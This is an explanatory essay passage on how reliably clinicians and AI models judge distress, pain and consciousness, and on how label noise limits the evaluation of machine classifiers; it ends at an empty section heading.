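A chatbot or a helpline volunteer may have to judge distress from the last thing somebody said, whereas a diagnosis of depression considers symptoms over at least two weeks. *CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied such judgements using recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. Five experts from clinical psychology, counselling and mental health research rated 194 clips of patients speaking, on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (overwhelmed with intense distress). The experts had the audio, the transcript, the preceding conversation and a written description of each level.

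On average, any two of the five experts gave a clip the same rating only 50.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but handles any number of raters, was 0.439. On an ordered scale, alpha penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The written descriptions were evidently not enough for the experts to agree on how much distress they heard. Practising together on sample clips might have helped.

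The recordings were YouTube teaching videos in which actors, trainees or clinicians played the patients. This protects privacy, but nobody could check the ratings against self-report, because an actor who sounds desperate may feel fine.

Hu and colleagues then tested ten open-source audio language models, which accept sound as well as text, on 1,802 clips. The best result came from Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, which was within one level of the reference label on 90.0% of clips when given both the audio and the transcript, with an average error of 0.72 levels. The weakest model, SALMONN-7B from 2023, came within one level on about 34%. Adding the audio to the transcript improved eight of the ten models, four of them by a statistically significant margin. In one clip, labeled 5, a patient who sounds close to tears talks about no longer seeing the point of trying. Two of the three leading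 models rated this clip 3 from the transcript alone and 4 with the audio added.

The 90% figure measures Gemma's agreement with labels that came from another AI model. OpenAI's GPT-audio described the emotional state in each clip, and software picked the level whose written description was closest in meaning. The experts' median rating was within one level of these labels on only 81.4% of the clips they rated, and it was off by an average of 0.86 levels. Gemma matched the labels more closely than the experts did, although on a larger set of clips. This doesn't show that Gemma judges distress better than they do, because two AI models may simply describe voices in similar ways. Coming within one level is also easy, since a program that always answered 3 would pass on every clip labelled 2, 3 or 4. The models ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers scored them against the experts,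 so the study is better evidence of which models are ahead than of how accurate any of them is.

In another clip, a patient who is afraid of driving rates the anxiety of starting the car as a nine. The label is 1, because the patient says this steadily and with laughter. Both numbers may be right, since the patient is rating an imagined drive and the label applies to the moment of speaking. A chatbot that relied on tone of voice alone would miss the anxiety the patient had just reported.

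### Pain ratings by staff and patients

Hospital staff rate pain every day, so there is far more evidence about pain than about distress in speech. Between 1990 and 2016, researchers published 80 studies of 20,496 patients that compared professionals' pain ratings with patients' own within 24 hours. Professionals underestimated pain by at least a tenth of the scale in 62 of the studies and overestimated it by that much in one. The other 17 found no difference that large. Ten of the 11 best studies found underestimation, and the gap tended to widen as pain became more severe.

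In *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department*, 100 patients rated their pain at 8.24 out of 10 on average, and nurses rated it at 6.77. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.53, so nurses and patients also disagreed about which patients were in more pain, and adding 1.5 points to every nurse's rating would not have corrected this. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* found that doctors in another emergency department underestimated pain in 70.1% of 77 cases and overestimated it in 16.9%. Nearly half the patients rated their pain at 8 or above, but the doctors rated only about a quarter that high.

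*Congruence between health professionals' and patients' pain ratings*, a literature review by Solomon, concludes that clinicians with more experience seem to underestimate pain more. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* reports that underestimation appears as early as university and affects women and ethnic minorities most.

A popular explanation, which probably accounts for part of the gap, is that clinicians see so much severe suffering that their idea of extreme pain changes. A nurse's 7 and a patient's 8 could then describe the same pain, and the nurse would not really be wrong. But a higher bar for extreme pain should lower clinicians' ratings for all patients alike, so it doesn't explain why they underrate the pain of women and minorities more.

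Some clinicians suspect that patients exaggerate their pain to get treatment sooner. Some patients surely do, and comparing a patient's pain rating with a clinician's can't show which is right in a given case. But patients also have reasons to understate their pain, and a clinician who discounts every patient's rating will undertreat those who understated theirs.

### Patients who cannot answer

For patients who can't rate their own pain, nurses score signs they can observe. PAINAD, a common scale for advanced dementia, gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, moaning or crying out, facial expression, body language, and how easily someone can console the patient. The Premature Infant Pain Profile scores three facial movements in newborns (a bulging brow, tightly squeezed eyes and a deepened fold beside the nose), along with heart rate and blood oxygen. It also allows for how premature the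 baby is and whether it was asleep.

Trained raters who watch the same patient usually agree well on these scales, because each item is concrete. It's less clear that the total score measures pain. In patients who can still speak, observer scores generally correlate only moderately with self-report. The correlation is stronger when the patient is moving, because someone with a constant ache may show no sign of it at rest. A PAINAD score of 4 also doesn't mean the same as a patient's own rating of 4 out of 10. People with dementia also moan and stiffen when they are frightened or lonely, so a high score may reflect distress other than pain.

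Observers' ratings of pain are harder to check in newborns, who cannot report what they feel. In a trial published in 2010, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues gave babies either sugar solution or water before a heel prick. The sugar lowered their scores on the Premature Infant Pain Profile but did not measurably reduce the brain's response to the prick. The sugar may have calmed the babies' faces without relieving the pain, or the brain signal may reflect the injury and not how unpleasant it feels.

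Even an imperfect scale is probably better than none. CareSearch's *Barriers to Pain Management*, an overview for palliative care, says staff tend to under-assess pain in some groups, including people with cognitive impairment and patients in newborn intensive care, partly because they don't use the scales designed for these groups. The overview also cites a systematic review in which less experienced professionals used pain tools inaccurately. So experience seems to help people apply a scale, even though it makes their unaided estimates lower.

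### What a face can reveal

Both scales rely partly on the face, and psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on six emotions, including anger, fear and sadness, and concluded that facial movements are a poor guide to what a person feels. People scowled in fewer than a third of the cases in which they were angry, and they often scowled when they were not, such as when they were concentrating or had heard a bad joke. In many of the studies where observers read faces well, they looked at posed photographs and chose from a short list of emotions. Observers agreed less when they had to use their own words.

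Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues replied that testing only six emotions, each with one fixed expression, was too crude. They argued that people express many more emotions, which blend into each other, and that observers also use the voice and posture. In 2021 Cowen's team used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 types of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But the network had learned from people's labels for faces, and nobody had asked the people in the videos how they felt. These patterns could also hold across millions of videos even if judgements about any one person were often wrong. A bedside monitor has to be right about one person, so Barrett's objection matters more there.

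The evidence is somewhat better for a facial expression of pain, which was not one of the six emotions. In many studies, people in pain lowered their brows, narrowed their eyes and raised their upper lips, and automated pain recognition uses the same movements. Miriam Kunz and colleagues found in 2007 that people with dementia showed stronger facial responses to painful pressure than healthy people of the same age. A grimace is therefore a good reason to check for pain in someone who can't speak, though a still face is much weaker evidence that they aren't in pain.

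### What training and structure can change

Explicit criteria can remove disagreements that arise when assessors use one word in two ways, as American and British psychiatrists did with "schizophrenia". Structured interviews help assessors ask about the same symptoms, and training teaches nurses to recognise the same facial signs. Patients may still give a different answer the next day, and assessors must still decide how much sadness is excessive.

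Structured assessment also can't help much if the assessor doesn't believe the patient. *Diagnostic Bias*, a commentary in a psychiatric journal, describes a study by Eack and colleagues in which African Americans were more than three times as likely as white patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. The disparity was strongly related to clinicians' answers when asked whether each patient seemed honest. Explicit criteria for schizophrenia had existed for decades by then, but a clinician who distrusts a patient's denial of symptoms can still record them as present.

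Training nurses to agree will not correct their underestimation of pain, because they can all agree on a rating that is too low. When patients can speak, the simplest correction is to ask them for a rating and record it alongside the nurse's. This correction isn't available for infants and people with advanced dementia, and nobody knows how much of their pain observers miss.

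## How often do examiners miss consciousness?

After a severe brain injury, an examiner may have to judge whether a patient is aware of anything. The patient can't report being aware, so the examiner looks for behaviour that a reflex could not produce. When researchers repeat the examination more carefully, they find signs of awareness in roughly a third to two fifths of patients whom another examiner had judged vegetative. Researchers disagree about how serious most of these errors are.

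### Telling the states apart

Unlike vegetative patients, those in a minimally conscious state show some signs of awareness, and researchers divide them into two groups. A patient who follows a moving mirror with their eyes but shows no grasp of language is in the lower group (MCS minus), and one who moves a foot when asked is in the upper group (MCS plus). Patients emerge from the minimally conscious state when they can answer simple questions reliably or use everyday objects properly. Patients with locked-in syndrome are aware but almost completely paralysed, usually by damage to the brainstem, so they can appear to have a disorder of consciousness when they do not.

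The standard tool for separating these states is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R). Its 23 items are grouped into six subscales, each running from reflexes to behaviour that needs thought. The examiner needs little more than a mirror, a ball, a cup and a comb.

| Subscale | Compatible with the vegetative state | Shows minimal consciousness | Shows emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory | Startles at a noise or turns towards it | Moves on command | |
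| Visual | Blinks at a threat | Fixes on, follows, reaches for or recognises an object | |
| Motor | Pulls a limb away from pain | Touches the painful spot, handles an object, or makes a habitual movement such as scratching the nose | Uses objects for their purpose |
| Mouth and speech | Moves the mouth or makes sounds | Says an intelligible word | |
| Communication | None | Tries to answer yes or no, but unreliably | Answers accurately |
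| Arousal | Opens the eyes | Not used to separate the states | |

A patient is diagnosed as vegetative only if their scores stay in the second column on every subscale. One behaviour from the third column is enough for a diagnosis of minimal consciousness, so a single misread movement can change the result. The scale therefore counts obeying a command only if the patient does so on three of four trials. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Coma Recovery Scale-Revised*, a summary by an American rehabilitation hospital, suggests scoring a behaviour only if the examiner believes nine out of ten observers would accept it.

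The total score, from 0 to 23, is a poor substitute for looking at the individual behaviours. *Cross-cultural adaptation and multicentric validation of the Italian version* notes that a patient with a total of 7 may be vegetative or minimally conscious. In one study of 252 patients, everyone who scored 10 or more was at least minimally conscious by the scale's own criteria, but 22% of the conscious patients scored below 10.

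### The team's opinion against the scale

The best-known figure for missed consciousness comes from a Belgian study of 103 patients in intensive care, neurology and rehabilitation units, *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2009). The doctors, nurses and therapists treating each patient first agreed on a diagnosis from their daily observations. An experienced researcher then examined the patient once with the CRS-R. Of the 44 patients the teams judged vegetative, 18 (41%) showed signs of awareness.

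The researchers recorded a diagnosis as uncertain if even one member of a team disagreed. They did this for 18 other patients, 16 of whom (89%) turned out to be conscious. As with capacity on the Lausanne ward, disagreement among the staff was a useful warning.

The researchers knew the team's diagnosis before they examined the patient, which may have encouraged them to look harder for signs of consciousness in patients labelled vegetative. Schnakers and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that false positives are less likely because the scale requires repeated responses. They also report that errors were significantly more common in long-standing cases (14 of 29) than in recent ones (4 of 15), but a standard chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

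*The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar study in China of 137 patients at least 28 days after their injury. The treating clinicians judged 89 of them vegetative. One CRS-R examination reclassified 22 of the 89 (24.7%) as minimally conscious. After at least five examinations within a week, the number rose to 34 (38.2%), and one more patient had emerged from the minimally conscious state. Repetition may not fully explain the increase, because the examiners also asked families what interested the patient and tried using personal objects.

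These percentages are shares of vegetative diagnoses that were wrong. The share of conscious patients whom clinicians missed is a different figure, which can be calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts. By the repeated CRS-R, 82 of the 137 patients were conscious, and clinicians relying on everyday observation had called 35 of those vegetative, so their sensitivity for detecting awareness was 57%. They were very cautious about saying that a patient was conscious, and credited only one of the 55 vegetative patients with awareness, a specificity of 98%.

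Examiners mostly missed visual signs. In the Belgian study, 8 of the 18 reclassified patients showed only purposeful eye movements, and in the Chinese study 26 of 34 showed a visual sign, often along with others. A nurse washing or turning a patient may never move an object slowly in front of the patient's eyes. The choice of stimulus also matters. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients followed a moving mirror more readily than a moving person or object, and turned towards their own name more readily than towards other sounds.

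### Six examinations instead of one

Even an expert with the right scale can examine a patient at a bad moment. In *The Repetition of Behavioral Assessments in Diagnosis of Disorders of Consciousness*, Wannez, Heine and colleagues (2017) examined 123 patients with long-standing disorders of consciousness at least six times within ten days. They treated the best of the six results as the correct diagnosis and counted how many patients would have had a lower one if the examiners had stopped earlier. They repeated the analysis using the best of seven results for the 58 patients who had a seventh examination.

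| Examinations so far | Wrong, compared with the best of six (123 patients) | Wrong, compared with the best of seven (58 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% |
| 2 | 24% | 34% |
| 3 | 17% | 26% |
| 4 | 9% | 17% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 6 | 0% by definition | 3% |

Wannez and colleagues recommend at least five examinations, because the diagnosis after five no longer differed significantly from the reference. But each examination also counted towards the reference, so the error had to shrink as examinations were added, and would have done so even if the extra ones had added only noise. The right-hand column covers only some of the patients, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but a longer series gives more chances of a higher best result, which tends to make a single examination look worse.

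The best-of-six rule also never corrects a false positive. Suppose an examiner wrongly sees a sign of awareness in 5% of examinations of an unaware patient. Over six examinations, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 26%, and one is enough to set the diagnosis. Wannez and colleagues checked for this by analysing only the 100 patients who had reached their best diagnosis at least twice, and the number of examinations still made a significant difference. In the hypothetical example, the chance of two or more mistakes is only about 3%, so this is a good check on random errors, but it can't detect the errors of an examiner who misreads the same reflex every time.

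Most of the variation probably came from the patients. The sixth examination alone disagreed with the reference about as often as the first (37% and 36%), so patients were not simply recovering during the study. Everyone who seemed minimally conscious at the first examination also showed signs of it again later. The best-of-six rule therefore measures a patient's best performance, which is the right thing to know before withdrawing treatment, but not their usual state.

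### How serious are the errors?

*How often is the diagnosis of the permanent vegetative state incorrect?* reviewed five studies of 236 patients with a vegetative diagnosis. Later examiners reclassified 80 of them (34%) as having some awareness. Derick Wade, the British rehabilitation doctor who wrote the review and is sometimes paid to assess such patients, argues that most of the 80 had merely crossed an artificial boundary on a continuous scale, often with very little change in behaviour, and that an apparently vegetative patient with good awareness is rare. He thinks it badly misleading that many people who read that 40% of vegetative diagnoses are wrong imagine that 40% of these patients are fully aware and trapped in their bodies.

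Wade's other objections are about the evidence. Some patients may have improved between the original diagnosis and the check. Researchers seldom report the opposite error, in which a patient judged minimally conscious is really vegetative, and journals may prefer studies that find misdiagnosis. He also denies that following an object with the eyes is valid evidence of awareness. *From scales to circuits* also notes that recent studies question whether fixing the eyes on an object is a sign of consciousness. Without the eight patients who showed only eye movements, the Belgian figure would fall from 41% to 23%.

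The two newer studies of clinicians' judgement partly address this. In Belgium, the team's diagnosis included observations from the previous 24 hours, which left little time for recovery. Wang and colleagues did report the opposite error, which they found in one of 48 patients using a single CRS-R.

Much of the remaining dispute depends on which errors count as serious. The table below lists each type of error separately and includes a Dutch survey by van Erp and colleagues that Wade summarises. It gives ranges where the published counts may overlap.

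| Study, and who made the vegetative diagnosis | Any sign of awareness | Responded to language, or better | Had emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnakers and colleagues: treating team | 18 of 44 (41%) | 4 to 8 (9–18%) | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues: treating clinicians | 35 of 89 (39%) | 5 or 6 (6–7%) | 1 (1%) |
| Van Erp and colleagues: treating doctor | 17 of 41 (41%) | 6 (15%) | 2 (5%) |
| Wannez and colleagues: one CRS-R examination | 22 of 62 (35%) | 16 (26%) | 0 |

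Wade is right that serious errors are rare if only the last column counts. But the column before it is hard to dismiss as the result of artificial boundaries. A patient who can move a foot on request might learn to answer questions that way, but nobody will try to teach this to a patient they believe is vegetative.

Missing even slight awareness can harm a patient. Painful stimulation activates similar brain networks in minimally conscious patients and healthy people, so minimally conscious patients probably feel pain and may need treatment for it. They also have a better chance of recovery than vegetative patients, which affects decisions about continuing treatment. Until shortly before Wade's review, doctors in England and Wales could legally stop a vegetative patient's treatment as futile without weighing the patient's best interests, but had to weigh them for a minimally conscious patient.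 Wade prefers that doctors measure awareness with the CRS-R and base each decision on the patient's best interests rather than on the diagnostic category.

He also argues that patients who recover from a vegetative state are confused and forgetful at first, which would be strange if they had been fully aware all along. This is reasonable evidence about patients who recover, but not about those who never do. Brain recordings have shown that some of them may be conscious without any behaviour that the CRS-R could detect.

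In the worst errors Wade describes, the doctors had instead failed to ask whether the injury could explain the loss of consciousness. One patient had inflammation that spread up the spinal cord and damaged the brainstem, and a specialist service diagnosed a prolonged disorder of consciousness. The patient "woke up" on an antidepressant, and several people confirmed that the patient had full mental capacity. Brainstem damage and severe depression had together made the patient unresponsive. A careful look at which parts of the brain were damaged would have raised doubts about the diagnosis, whereas a more sensitive behavioural scale might not have helped.

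### Responding under anaesthesia

During many operations, the anaesthetist paralyses the patient with a muscle-blocking drug. A paralysed patient who is accidentally awake can't show it, so the usual way to find out is to ask them afterwards or wait for them to complain.

The isolated forearm technique checks for consciousness during the operation. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm before giving the muscle-blocking drug, so that the drug can't reach the forearm, and then asks the patient to squeeze a hand. Researchers count a response as connected consciousness, meaning awareness of the outside world. The two methods give very different figures.

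| Measure | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Later reports of awareness, muscle-blocking drug used | UK national audit | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Later reports of awareness, caesarean under general anaesthetic | UK national audit | About 1 in 670 |
| Response to command just after insertion of a breathing tube | 260 adults | 12 (4.6%) |
| The same, in people aged 18 to 40 | 338 adults | 37 (11%) |
| Response at any time, 22 studies combined | 1,131 adults | 393 (34.8%) |

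The first two rows come from the Royal College of Anaesthetists. Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017) studied the 260 adults at six hospitals in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*. Five of the 12 who responded squeezed a second time to indicate that they were in pain. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues found the higher rate in younger adults. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) combined the 22 studies in *Isolated forearm technique*.

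Forgetting explains much of the gap. None of the 253 patients Sanders and colleagues questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. Anaesthetic drugs can block the formation of memories at doses too low to remove consciousness, so a person may be awake and in pain but unable to recall it an hour later. Patients also forget pain from before the operation starts. The anaesthetic propofol often stings as it enters the vein, and many patients wince. In *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, only about 10% remembered the pain the next day, and their reactions at the time didn't reliably predict who would.

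The methods also differ in ways unrelated to memory. The audit counted only cases that somebody reported, and studies that interview patients with set questions find more, around 1 or 2 in 1,000. The forearm studies often tested patients just after the anaesthetist had inserted a breathing tube, which is a strong stimulus. Many of the older forearm studies also used light anaesthesia, and Linassi and colleagues judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens inadequate. Their figure of 34.8% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary surgery today, and the figures of 4.6% and 11% are more useful.

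Researchers also disagree about what a squeeze means. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that patients in these studies rarely move to show that they are awake until someone gives them a command. In two trials with 300 lightly anaesthetised patients who had received no muscle-blocking drug, nobody responded to commands. Pandit suggests that paralysis arouses the brain, because the brain sends an instruction to move and receives no sign that the body has moved, and so the technique partly causes the arousal it detects.

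To test whether patients understood the command, Lennertz and colleagues also spoke nonsense to them. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, and four responded only to the nonsense (p = 0.049). This is modest evidence of understanding, and it suggests that some of the movements were just reactions to a voice. In *Making brain monitoring routine*, Berger-Estilita, Absalom and Gelb (2026) accept that responding to a command shows that the cortex is working to some extent, but say that what patients experience in these episodes is still unknown.

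The reference standard determines whether a monitor missed consciousness in the 12 patients who squeezed a hand. If the monitor gave no alert during those squeezes, researchers would count 12 correct results when testing it against what patients remember, but 12 misses when testing it against the forearm technique.

### Do examiners agree?

Experienced examiners usually agree well on the CRS-R. When 27 examiners used an Italian version, kappa for the final diagnosis was 0.79. Agreement varies more between individual subscales. In the scale's original reliability study, which had only 20 patients, kappa was 0.88 for communication and 0.86 for the auditory items but 0.58 for the visual ones. A Norwegian study of 31 patients by Løvstad and colleagues found 0.46 for the visual items. Several later studies report 0.85 or higher, so training can probably fix much of this disagreement. It matters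 because eye movements are the signs that most often overturn a vegetative diagnosis.

Løvstad's team also compared examiners with different amounts of experience. An experienced examiner who tested the same patients on consecutive days was fairly consistent on the auditory items (kappa 0.71) and the visual items (0.86). A less experienced examiner was less consistent on both (0.35 and 0.57). That examiner's two tests were a day further apart, which gave the patients more time to change, but the difference in consistency is large. Having met a patient before made almost no difference to agreement.

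Emergency departments and intensive care units mostly use a quicker tool, the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye opening, speech and movement. *Inter-rater reliability of the Full Outline of UnResponsiveness score* (Fischer, Rüegg and colleagues, 2010) described agreement between examiners using the scale as inconsistent, and noted that they can't score the speech of a patient with a tube in the windpipe. Training seems to help. In *Inter‐rater Reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale Between Triage and Resuscitation Nurses*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 nurses 19 hours of training, then had pairs of them score 875 injured patients no more than five minutes apart, and found high agreement.

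The Glasgow scale works well for tracking whether an injured patient is getting worse, but it has no item that tests whether the patient's eyes follow an object. Two well-trained nurses can therefore give a patient the same score without either of them checking whether the patient's eyes follow a mirror. Wang and colleagues found that hospitals used this scale for almost all their patients, including those whose awareness clinicians had missed.

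## Can a machine be more accurate than the people who labelled its data?

Most systems that detect incapacity, distress or consciousness learn from labels, the answers that human assessors gave for earlier cases. Such a system can become more accurate than the assessors. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a model built to imitate experts' predictions could outperform the experts (recounted in Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*). Showing that this has happened is harder, because researchers usually test such systems against more labels of the same kind.

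### Real and measured accuracy

A machine's real accuracy is the share of people whose state it judges correctly. Its measured accuracy is the share for whom its answer matches the label. Suppose the state is either present or absent, the machine's real accuracy is *a*, the labels' accuracy is *b*, and the two make their errors independently. They match when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give:

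measured accuracy = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the machine is right 95% of the time and the labels are right 85% of the time, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%. The table compares it with three other machines tested on the same labels.

| Machine | Real accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 85% |
| Errs independently of the labels | 95% | 81.5% |
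| Errs independently of the labels | 85% | 74.5% |
| Reproduces every label, including the wrong ones | 85% | 100% |

When machines are tested against the assessors' labels, the one that reproduces the assessors' mistakes gets the best score, although it is no more accurate than they are. It can do this for new patients only if the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if nurses regularly overlook awareness in patients who show it only by moving their eyes, a machine trained on the nurses' labels may learn to classify such patients as unaware, and those errors will be scored as correct.

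Something similar seems to have happened with recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Experts who sort these recordings into normal and abnormal agree with one another about 82–88% of the time. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that this level did not limit the accuracy of models tested on TUAB, a dataset labelled by a single team. According to the paper, this is because a model can learn to replicate one team's judgement.

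In *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023) define peak ground truth as the point beyond which a closer match with the labels no longer improves real performance. They suggest that it probably lies between the rate at which different assessors agree and the rate at which one assessor agrees with their own earlier answers. The concept is a useful warning against pursuing the last few points on a benchmark, but their estimate can set the limit too low. If an assessor answered yes-or-no questions with 85% accuracy and made fresh random errors each time, their two sets of answers would match in only 74.5% of cases, while a perfect machine would match either set in 85%.

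Label errors distort some measures more than others, especially when the state is uncommon. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 have the state, and the assessors are right about 85% of those who have it and 85% of those who don't. They will label as positive 85 of the 100 and 135 of the other 900, 220 people in all. A perfect machine flags exactly the 100 who have the state. Only 85 of them are among the 220 with positive labels, so the machine's measured sensitivity is 39%.

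The same labels can make a well-calibrated system look badly calibrated. A system that gave each of these 1,000 people a 10% chance of having the state would be correct, but it would seem to underestimate the probability because 22% of them have a positive label. A developer who raised its probabilities to match the labels would make its calibration worse. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) found that this kind of adjustment can worsen calibration, and shows that collecting more cases generally does not remove the bias.

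### What agreement reveals about accuracy

If researchers knew how accurate the labels were, they could easily correct for the errors. For example, if a system scores 81.5% against labels that are 85% accurate, its real accuracy is (0.815 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 95%. Usually, though, researchers know only how often the assessors agree with each other.

Two independent assessors with an accuracy of 85% are both right in 72.25% of cases and both wrong in 2.25%, so they agree in 74.5%. The calculation also works in reverse. If they agree in a share *A* of cases, the accuracy of each is

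b = ½ × (1 + √(2A − 1))

The two interviewers at the Maudsley Hospital agreed about the capacity of 91% of their patients, which would make each about 95% accurate. In the DSM-5 field trial in Houston, the published kappa implies that two clinicians agreed about major depression in roughly 65% of patients, which would make each about 78% accurate. On the same assumptions, about 25% of those patients really had major depression, so a program that never diagnosed it would have been right about 75% of the time.

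These results depend on strong assumptions. There must be a fact that the assessors can be right or wrong about. The assessors must be equally accurate, and they must do better than chance, because an accuracy of 15% would produce the same 74.5% agreement. Their errors must also be independent of each other and symmetric, which means equally likely whether the state is present or absent.

The assumption of symmetry clearly fails for consciousness. In the study by Wang and colleagues, clinicians detected 57% of the aware patients and correctly identified 98% of the unaware ones, for an overall accuracy of about 74%. Two such clinicians working independently would agree on about 69% of the patients, from which the formula would estimate their accuracy at 81%. The formula also would not show that nearly all their errors were failures to detect awareness.

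Shared errors are even more misleading. Suppose assessors all make the same mistake in one case out of ten, perhaps because none was taught to check for a particular sign, and their errors in the other cases are independent. If each is 85% accurate overall, any two will agree in about 91% of cases. A researcher who applied the formula would conclude that each assessor was 95% accurate.

Xu and colleagues derive an upper limit on assessors' accuracy from weaker assumptions. Two assessors agree at least as often as they are both right. If each has accuracy b, and one being right never makes the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least b² of the time. Their accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate, which is 86% for 74.5% agreement. Agreement doesn't set a minimum accuracy, because assessors can agree and both be wrong.

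### The limit for graded scores

Pain and distress are often labelled on a scale, and researchers then report the correlation between the machine's scores and the labels. Suppose each label is the sum of the true level and a random error. The label's reliability is the share of its variation between people that comes from the true level. If the machine's errors are unrelated to those in the labels, then

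correlation with the labels = correlation with the true level × √reliability

The machine's correlation with the labels can't exceed the square root of the labels' reliability, since no correlation is greater than 1. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the underlying relationship in 1904.

When two equally good assessors rate the same people, the correlation between their ratings estimates the reliability of each. If two nurses' pain ratings correlate at 0.64, a perfect pain monitor would correlate with either nurse at 0.80. The nurses' correlation with each other is lower because both nurses make errors. Averaging the ratings of five such nurses would raise the reliability to 0.90, and a perfect monitor would correlate with that average at 0.95.

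But the calculation treats any error the nurses share as part of the true level. If they all rate pain 1.5 points too low, the correlation doesn't change. If they all underrate women's pain in particular, a monitor that did the same could get a higher correlation than one that measured everyone's pain correctly.

### Votes and weighted votes

The simplest way to improve labels is to have several people assess each case. If three independent assessors are each 85% accurate, all three are right in 61.4% of cases and exactly two in another 32.5%, so their majority vote is right in 93.9%. With five assessors, the majority would be right in 97.3%.

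Voting helps much less when assessors share a bias. In the group whose members all make the same mistake in one case out of ten, a vote of three is right in only 89.2% of cases, and adding more voters could never raise that above 90%. Professionals usually underestimate patients' pain, so averaging many nurses' ratings would mostly give a more stable underestimate.

A machine can benefit from something like a vote even if only one person labelled each case, because it learns from many similar cases. *Transcendence* (2024) found that models trained on the chess games of human players can play better than those players. When such a model always picks its most probable move, it in effect takes a majority vote among the players, so the others outvote one player's blunder. The paper found that this works in practice only if the training data are diverse. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*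 (2025), it also requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated the same effect with two labellers. Each was more likely to answer "yes" for cases with a higher value on some measurement, but chose partly at random. Each labelled half of the 1,000 training cases. On new cases, a simple model trained on these labels agreed with the labellers at a kappa of about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the labellers. Agreement with the model was higher because it always gave the likelier answer, whereas both labellers chose partly at random. The model usually kept this advantage when the labellers had different thresholds for answering "yes", but could lose it when they used information that the model didn't have.

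Richie and colleagues show that a machine's performance can exceed the level of agreement between labellers, which many researchers have treated as the upper limit. Agreement still helps somewhat to predict performance, since the model tended to do better in the simulations where the labellers agreed more.

A plain majority vote gives a careless assessor as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, described a way to estimate each assessor's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. The method starts with a provisional answer for every case, such as the majority view. It treats these answers as correct and estimates how often each assessor misses the state and how often each raises a false alarm. It then recalculates the probable answer for each case, giving more weight to the more accurate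 assessors, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*) fitted a modern version of Dawid and Skene's model to the original data, in which anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. For all but five patients, the model gave one category a probability close to 1. They also fitted it to the judgements of five dentists who looked for tooth decay on X-rays. Four of the dentists were very good at recognising healthy teeth but worse at recognising decay, and the fifth showed the opposite pattern. A hospital could use the same method to distinguish doctors who seldom find incapacity from doctors who find it too readily.

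*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 labellers: five experts, five mediocre ones and two who were wrong at least half the time. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the right answers six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points without the two bad labellers, and rose to 8.7–10.8 points when the labellers made more misses than false alarms. When doctors on ordinary wards judge capacity, their errors are mostly misses, so a majority vote among them may discard a lot of information.

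This generally takes at least three assessors. The yes-or-no answers of two assessors fall into four combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so they supply three independent figures. But there are five unknowns: how common the state is, and the sensitivity and specificity of each assessor. Three assessors supply seven figures for seven unknowns. Hanada and Futami confirm that one assessor isn't generally enough and that three useful ones can be. Two are enough if researchers can divide the cases into two groups, with the state more common in one than in the other, and if the assessors' error rates are the same in both. That second condition is doubtful if one group contains more borderline patients.

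All these estimates assume that, among people in the same true state, one assessor's error doesn't make another's more likely. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated medical tests whose errors were correlated, and found that assuming independence gave biased estimates of the tests' accuracy. Treating one imperfect test as the truth also caused substantial bias. They recommend allowing for correlation even when researchers aren't sure it exists, since this reduces precision only slightly.

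Doctors' errors are likely to be correlated, because some patients are hard for everyone to judge. Plain incapacity is easier for any doctor to recognise, just as a severe case of a disease is easier for any test to detect. Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists also judged the patients from the same standard form. If the form left out something important, they could all have been wrong in the same way, and the model would still have given the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

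### Outcomes, richer signals and circular validation

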